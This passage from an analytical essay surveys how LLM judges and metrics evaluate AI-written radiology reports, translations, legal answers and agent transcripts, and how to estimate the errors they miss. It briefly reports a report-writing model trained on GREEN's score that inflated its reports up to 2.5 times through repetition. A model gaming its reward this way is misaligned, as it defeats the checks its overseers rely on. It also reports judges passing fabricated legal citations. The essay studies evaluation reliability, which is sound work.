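| Effusion on the wrong side | 0.83 |
| Pneumothorax on the wrong side | 0.78 |
| Effusion missing | 0.67 |
| Pneumothorax missing | 0.33 |
| Both correct, plus an invented urgent finding | 0.33 |
| Everything described as normal | 0 |
| Both missing, plus an invented urgent finding | −0.50 |

Missing the pneumothorax lowers the score twice as much as missing the effusion, as it should if the weights are right. But a draft that puts the pneumothorax in the wrong lung scores higher than one that omits the effusion, which is harder to defend because a doctor who trusted the first draft might treat the healthy side. This happens because the formula leaves an urgent finding two thirds of its credit after one significant mistake, but leaves a less urgent finding only half. So even when the weights reflect the right priorities,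 the formula that combines them can produce a doubtful ranking.

### RadMatch: tiers and a count

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this arithmetic. It splits both reports into individual findings, matches those that describe the same thing and grades the differences. It assigns each finding to one of four tiers (critical, urgent, notable or routine), adapted from the American College of Radiology's guidance on how quickly doctors must act. Its main output is the number of errors in the top three tiers.

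RadMatch includes normal findings, which CRIMSON ignores. If a doctor ordered a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error. The same omission is routine if nobody asked about a clot. When two matched findings belong to different tiers, RadMatch assigns the error to the higher one. "No pulmonary edema" is usually a routine statement, but if the radiologist reported moderate edema (fluid in the lungs), the mistake counts as urgent. This rule suits dropped negations well because the resulting false sentence often looks unremarkable.

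A simple count gives every significant error the same weight. A missed tension pneumothorax adds 1 to the total, and so does a missed 7 mm gallbladder polyp, which is only notable. RadMatch also calculates precision and recall for critical and urgent findings alone.

Corbière and colleagues compared AI systems that write reports from CT scans with a fixed report that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 runs, the AI system made a significantly higher number of significant errors than the fixed report did, often by adding findings that the radiologist had not reported. But the fixed report misses every life-threatening abnormality. Giving critical findings more weight could reverse some of these comparisons, as it does for A and B.

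### Agreement with radiologists

GREEN, the usual point of comparison, is an earlier metric in which a language model lists errors in six categories, such as missing findings and wrong locations, and labels each as clinically significant or not. Baharoon and colleagues compared GREEN with CRIMSON on ReXVal, using the radiologists' counts of significant errors. ReXVal contains 50 original reports and four candidate reports for each, with each candidate chosen because it scored well on a different older metric. The table shows agreement with the radiologists, measured by Kendall's tau.

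| Candidates chosen with | GREEN score | GREEN error count | CRIMSON score | CRIMSON error count | CRIMSON weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| RadGraph | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

CRIMSON's score did better than GREEN's in two rows and worse in the other two. The last two columns are better evidence on weighting because they use the same detected errors. Weighting raised agreement in every row, by 0.04 to 0.08, though the margins of error overlap. The result supports giving harmless errors little or no weight. It can't show how much more an urgent finding should count than a less urgent one, because the radiologists recorded only whether an error was significant.

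CRIMSON also passed all 30 cases in RadJudge, a set of difficult comparisons on which three radiologists agreed. GREEN passed 10, and no other metric passed more than 8. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because CRIMSON's developers also wrote RadJudge, whose categories closely follow CRIMSON's design, including its sensitivity to the patient's age and its handling of normal findings.

An outside comparison, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, was less favourable to CRIMSON. It tested both metrics with three language models on two other collections, and GREEN agreed better with experts in all six cases. On a collection covering nine kinds of imaging, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, agreement was 0.42 for GREEN and 0.22 for CRIMSON. Some of the gap may come from using CRIMSON outside chest X-rays and with models other than the one its developers chose,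 but GREEN also agreed better with experts on the chest X-ray collection.

The same study had the judge calculate a weighted score itself from a formula. This lowered agreement relative to GREEN in three of four tests, from 0.35 to 0.08 in the worst case. GREEN has the model list the errors and computes the score afterwards, which seems safer for any weighted scheme.

RadMatch has the best published results of the three. On ReXVal's total error counts, it reached 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists, while GREEN reached 0.63 and CRIMSON 0.65. On a new collection of body CT reports, it reached 0.45 for significant errors, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON. Radiologists who audited its decisions on 60 studies confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted.

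The metric's elaborate procedure probably doesn't explain its high agreement. When Corbière and colleagues asked the same language model directly how many significant errors a report contained, agreement was 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.42 on the CT reports, about the same as with the full method. The procedure's advantage is that someone can trace each counted error to a pair of findings and correct it. This also makes the metric harder to exploit. When other researchers used GREEN's score to train a report-writing model, the model's reports became up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

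### Whose weights, and for whom?

No experiment can determine how many clumsy phrases do as much harm as one wrong dose. Critics can fairly say that a weight of 5 or 0.5 makes a value judgement look like a measurement, and that the people who choose the weights rarely bear the consequences. But counting errors without weights is also a value judgement, because it treats a reversed warning and a missing comma as equally serious, which almost nobody would defend.

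A practical answer is to publish the number of errors at each level of severity along with the break-even weight, so that a hospital doesn't have to settle on an exact weight. If its doctors agree that a critical error is worse than 30 minor ones, they should choose system A, whether they would set the weight at 50 or 500. If one system makes fewer errors at every level, it scores better whatever the weights are.

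Experts also disagree more about how severe an error is than about whether there is one. For their CT collection, Corbière and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to insert clinically significant errors into reports. Two radiologists then read each report without knowing where the errors were. They recorded 1,582 errors but rated only 29% of them significant. Agreement between radiologists was 0.69 on the total number of errors and 0.40 on the number of significant ones. In the audit of RadMatch, radiologists lowered the severity of 25 of the 100 errors it had called significant and raised only 10 others, so RadMatch tends to exaggerate severity.

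Written rules can reduce this disagreement. Two people who apply CRIMSON's nodule thresholds to the same pair of measurements must reach the same verdict, even if a third would have set the threshold at 3 mm. Their shared verdict can still be wrong. Disagreement among radiologists also limits what validation can show. RadMatch already agrees with radiologists on significant errors slightly better than they agree with each other, so a metric that judged errors more accurately might not get a higher score.

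Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between patients. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old but may need investigation in a 25-year-old, so CRIMSON takes the patient's age and the reason for the scan into account. Translation metrics usually have no such information. Changing "8am" to "8pm" may make someone late for a film or double the gap between two doses, and MQM applies the same penalty for a major error in either case. Evaluators could take the text's purpose and likely reader as extra inputs. When the reader is unknown, it is sensible to assume they will act on the text without checking it.

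### Few severe cases, and some that nobody sees

Weighting critical errors more heavily makes a score depend on fewer events. If critical errors occur independently, B's five in 1,000 outputs are compatible with a true rate of about 1.6 to 11.7 per 1,000. With the other counts fixed, the break-even weight between A and B could then be as low as 13 or as high as 93. A had no critical errors, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000.

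The choice of weight also changes how certain the ranking is. At 5 points per critical error, B leads by 125 points, and that lead varies by chance alone with a standard deviation of about 19. At 100 points, A leads by 350 with a standard deviation of about 224, so a second test of the same size could easily reverse the ranking. Zerva and colleagues found a similar problem in real MQM data, where most scores were close to perfect and a few were very low.

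Larger samples help, but measuring a critical-error rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 outputs. An evaluation needs fewer outputs if it oversamples texts where severe errors are likely, such as instructions full of doses and negations, and then adjusts for how common those texts are in ordinary use. Lowering the weight on severe errors would also make the ranking more stable, but the scores would then largely miss the errors that matter most.

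All these calculations assume someone has found the errors. If an evaluator detects only one of B's five critical errors, B's total becomes 50 + w instead of 50 + 5w, and the break-even weight rises from 30 to 150. If it detects none, B wins at any weight. A critical error the evaluator detects but labels minor adds only 1 point, which has almost the same effect as missing it.

A developer who knows that the evaluator finds one critical error in five could multiply the weight of those errors by five. This would correct the average when comparing two systems, provided that the evaluator misses the same share of both systems' errors and raises no false alarms. It would not help a filter that checks one instruction at a time, because four of every five reversed warnings would still lose no points, and every false alarm would carry five times the penalty.

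## Judges in deployment: what gets through and how to check

To learn what a deployed judge misses, someone has to read the outputs it passed. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this for an ordering agent at their company, Lumivate.

### A gate that ignored its judge

The agent takes food and drink orders by chat, in English and Mandarin, for a Singapore coffee brand. It searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. In the study, a program played the customers. A judge then gave each conversation a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed overall.

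Human reviewers read the full transcripts, including the agent's calls to its tools. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had failed none of the conversations.

The gate did not use the judge's scores, so these figures don't show that the judge missed nearly every error. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note for 125, and the gate passed all 125. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. The judge had no category for either, and in 113 of the 114 cases it lowered the agent's brand-voice score. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe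 agent would check the cart for dairy first. The judge recorded this kind of case under brand voice too.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defect but the system discards its note. That is plausible, but they don't report how many of the notes were right. Two annotators labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a combined total of 16 conversations, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations. Unless the two sets of conversations differ a lot or both annotators missed many defects, most of the notes were false alarms, and a gate that acted on them would have blocked many good orders.

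The study covers one agent, and its simulated customers tended toward complicated conversations. Two catches out of nine are compatible with a true recall anywhere from 6% to 55%. Most of the defects span several turns, so the results are poor evidence of whether a judge would notice a wrong number in a single reply. The wiring fault offers a more general lesson, since a developer could have found it on the first try by planting one known defect and checking whether the gate stopped it.

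### A lenient examiner

In a test on legal writing, GPT-4o gave the wrong marks even though it had the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three language models take the written part of the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. This part of the exam asks for a full judgment on a case. Both the official committee and GPT-4o marked the answers. The committee marked them out of 100, with 50 needed to pass.

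| Model that wrote the answer | Total (committee / GPT-4o) | Use of legal provisions, out of 30 (committee / GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 / 88 | 0 / 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 / 90 | 0 / 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 / 85 | 0 / 28 |

The committee failed all three answers, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o's scores for the best and worst answers differed by only five points, compared with 29 for the committee. Their scores were much closer on style and language. The answers cited legal provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist, and an invented article number looks just like a real one. One committee member said that GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

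Three answers and one prompt are a very small test, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The answers also had many large faults, so the result isn't specific to small errors. It does show that official criteria and a correct analysis are not enough to make a judge strict.

### How common are the errors?

How useful a flag is depends on how many outputs contain an error, and that rate is hard to measure. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, producing 565 clinical notes. Language models proposed thousands of possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the more important ones, and a third broke ties. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Some notes of telephone consultations recorded a physical examination.

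The researchers then repeated the review on a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction and everything else unchanged. The share of proposed errors that the reviewing model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes contained an error.

Clinicians who checked samples blind agreed with 32 of the 33 errors that the strict panel had upheld. But one of them, an author of the study, also judged all nine rejected candidates in the sample to be real errors, so the strict figure probably leaves some out. Fox and colleagues drew those nine from candidates that the panel had rated important, so they aren't typical of everything it rejected. A hospital that reads "31%" or "97%" in a vendor's report needs to see the reviewers' instructions to interpret the number.

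### The arithmetic of 100,000 outputs

Suppose a translation service produces 100,000 patient instructions and 0.5% of them, or 500, contain a severe error. A judge with a recall of 80% catches 400 and misses 100. If it also flags 5% of the other 99,500 instructions, it raises 4,975 false alarms, and only 7.4% of its 5,375 flags mark a severe error.

| Share with a severe error | Recall | False alarms on sound texts | Errors let through | Flags | Flags that are real |
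|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 5% | 100 | 5,375 | 7.4% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 5% | 25 | 5,450 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 1% | 100 | 1,395 | 28.7% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 1,000 | 8,750 | 45.7% |

Better recall protects patients but hardly changes the reviewers' workload, because nearly all the flags come from sound texts. Reducing false alarms cuts that workload but catches none of the 100 errors that the judge passed. If there were ten times as many errors, almost half of the same judge's flags would be real, so a judge that seemed precise on a test set full of errors can still give reviewers mostly false alarms in live use.

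Checking the 5,375 flags at three minutes each would take about 269 hours. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 12 flags out of 13 may also start to skim, and would then correct fewer than 400 errors.

### Recovering the true error rate

The judge in this example flags 5.4% of outputs when only 0.5% have a severe error, so its flag rate is a bad estimate of the error rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, corrects for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. Call the true error rate θ, the judge's recall r, its false-alarm rate f and the share of outputs it flags p. Flags come either from real errors or from sound texts, so

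p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

With the figures above, θ = (0.05375 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is correct.

People can only estimate r and f, by labelling some outputs and comparing their labels with the judge's. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply an error rate of 1.2%, more than twice the estimate at 5%. If it were 5.4%, the estimate would be negative.

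If people label 1,000 sound instructions to measure f, its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. That alone gives θ a standard error of 0.9 points, almost double the rate they want to measure. Reducing this to 0.1 points would take about 84,000 labelled instructions. People could reach the same precision by reading a random sample of about 5,000 instructions and counting the severe errors. The correction is therefore a poor way to measure rare errors with a judge like this one, though it can work well for common ones.

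Estimates of r and f from one system may also not hold for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured r − f, the denominator of the fraction, for judges that marked answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error about elevenfold. In the biology comparisons, using one model's figures to correct both produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

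The formula fails when the judge flags nothing. With p = 0, the estimate is −f / (r − f), which is zero or negative for any judge better than chance, whatever the true rate. The ordering agent's gate flagged none of the 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. Its measured recall and false-alarm rate there were therefore both zero, and the formula gives 0/0.

A judge that flags no errors can be reassuring only if someone has already shown that its recall is high. If a judge with 80% recall and no false alarms flags none of 1,000 outputs, the true error rate is probably below 0.4%.

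### How many severe cases a test needs

By the rule of three, if something has not happened in n independent cases, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate is x, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when x is roughly 3/n. For example, the gate caught none of 23 defects, so its recall for defects like these could still be as high as 13%.

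Applied to a judge that has caught every error in its test, the rule gives these limits:

| Severe errors in the test, all caught | Share the judge could still be missing |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the judge misses one of n inserted errors instead of none, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Each kind of error needs its own count, because testing on 300 wrong doses doesn't measure how often the judge misses dropped negations. Ten errors inserted into each of 30 similar leaflets provide less information than 300 independent cases.

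If 0.5% of outputs contain an error, collecting 300 natural errors would mean reading about 60,000 outputs. Most developers will have to insert errors instead, and those are probably easier for judges to catch. A sensible compromise is to use a large set of inserted errors to rule out bad judges and a smaller set of natural errors to measure how far recall drops.

### Checks with different weaknesses

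The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that models from one family can overlook the same errors, so a second language model may not catch what the judge misses. A check that works differently from the judge is more likely to catch those errors.

#### Exact comparison

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) provides the best direct evidence for combining a judge with fixed rules. The study used simulated AI agents that look up test results and order drugs in patient records. Ghafouri copied correct runs and inserted one error into each copy, making 416 faulty runs. Six open-weight judges reviewed them, and a rule-based program compared the agent's actions with the full record.

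| Inserted error | Faulty runs | Caught by the program | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Value from the record misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the program and the judges caught 97%. Combining only the six judges helped much less, because their mistakes largely overlapped. The share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged was 0.81 for the best single judge and about 0.85 for the six combined. One medical model, MedGemma 27B, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses on its own.

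But the 97% probably overstates how well the combination works. Ghafouri used the same program to choose the correct runs, so the program could not raise a false alarm on any of them. At least one of its rules fired on 25% of all the agents' original runs, often because of a real fault. The judges also raised false alarms. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real.

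For a translation, a program can list the numbers and units in the source and in the output, convert them to a common form and compare the lists. It would catch 250 mg in place of 25 mg every time, and with the right conversion it would accept 0.025 g. It would miss a dropped "not" and two doses that had swapped places, since the lists would still match. Harmless differences in format also cause mismatches, which is why Amrhein and Sennrich checked their mismatches by hand. Checking names requires a list of accepted spellings and translations. Even so, the check takes almost no compute, so a developer can run it on every output.

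#### Questions and answers

A reversed instruction changes the answer to an obvious question: should I take the next dose if I feel dizzy? Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, built a check on this idea for people who can't read the translation they are about to send:

1. A language model lists the facts in the English source, and a classifier discards any that contradict it.
2. A second language model writes questions about those facts.
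3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
4. The second model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
5. The score is the average similarity between the two sets of answers.

On COVID-19 texts with inserted errors, the score averaged 0.82 for misspellings and 0.50 for altered meanings. The difference was much smaller on natural errors in biomedical translations, where the average was 0.74 for the mildest category and 0.69 for critical errors.

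The researchers also simulated a decision to accept or reject each of these translations. AskQE agreed with the decision implied by professional annotations 75.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the XCOMET score. However, accepting nearly every translation would probably have scored almost as well as AskQE. A cruder version of AskQE, with a threshold of five mismatched answers, reached 74.2%, and it must have rejected very few translations because the average translation had only 3.4 questions.

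Averaging also hides small errors. Suppose two of three answers match perfectly and the third pair is "25 mg" and "250 mg". Half of the words in that pair match, so the translation scores 0.83. A person who saw the two answers side by side would spot the problem. But flagging every translation with at least one mismatch agreed with the annotations only 42.2% of the time, presumably because harmless rewording also changes answers. The method therefore seems better suited to helping someone check an important leaflet than to filtering thousands automatically. It also isn't fully independent of a judge, since language models write the questions and the answers.

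#### Paired tests before release

A paired test can expose a useless judge that would look adequate if tested only on faulty texts. When Ghafouri showed the judges only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones.

The test pairs should come from the developer's own material. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, none of the thresholds set on constructed notes carried over to notes from commercial scribes. The test should also include harmless edits and check whether a flag stops the output. In a small review of 40 explanations from the clinical judges, 9 noted that a reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe.

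#### A random sample as well as the flags

Reviewers who read only flagged outputs never see the errors that the judge passed, so they can't measure its recall. Reviewing a random sample of all outputs fixes this, and using the judge's scores as well can reduce how many outputs people need to review. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes a method that takes the average automatic score on a large set of texts and adds the average difference between human and automatic scores on a small random sample. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the automatic scores are badly wrong, whereas collecting more automatic scores alone doesn't remove their bias.

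This saves a share of human work roughly equal to the square of the correlation between human and automatic scores. For the judge with 80% recall and 5% false alarms, the correlation between flags and severe errors is only 0.23 because severe errors are rare, so the saving is about 5%.

Reviewers need around 60% fewer checks than with a simple random sample if they sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately, spend about a third of their checks on flagged outputs, and weight each group by its true size. In a related approach, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and set limits on the judge's plausible error rates, which cut the squared error of the estimates by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

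Two people need to read at least part of the sample. In the ordering study, one careful annotator found defects in 15 of 80 conversations, and the other found defects in only 9 of the same 80.

### Can a judge replace human review?

Supporters of judges can point out that the realistic alternative is often human review of a small sample. A random sample of 5,375 of the 100,000 instructions would include about 27 severe errors, while the same number of instructions flagged by the judge would include 400. People also miss errors in what they review. Doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. And a judge can sometimes rate the harm of an error as well as an expert. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), a judge rated how badly speech-recognition errors distorted clinical meaning and agreed with the reference labels 90% of the time. Its F1 on the significant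 distortions was 85%, compared with 92% and 70% for two clinicians.

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view and would use automated judging as a minimum check that catches known defects when they return, while people read transcripts to decide whether the agent is any good. Karp and colleagues likewise want mandatory human verification in law. Their case is strongest where one miss can injure someone. In the example, 100 wrong instructions reach patients even though the judge works exactly as measured. Careful human review can also do much better than the study of doctors suggests. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites work in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

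Both sides would keep the judge but disagree about whether the outputs it passes can be sent out without human review. The answer depends on how many severe errors reviewers catch. If they read all 100,000 instructions and caught 30% of the severe errors, 350 would remain, far more than the 100 the judge would leave. If they removed errors at the rate in the speech-recognition work, about 61 would remain. Using both would leave between 12 and 70 if the reviewers' misses were unrelated to the judge's, and more if both tended to miss the same subtle errors.

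For drug doses and discharge instructions, I would want both, because the second reading can prevent injuries that the judge alone would allow.

A hospital can measure how much staff review adds by planting known errors in some of the texts they read, the same way it would test a judge.
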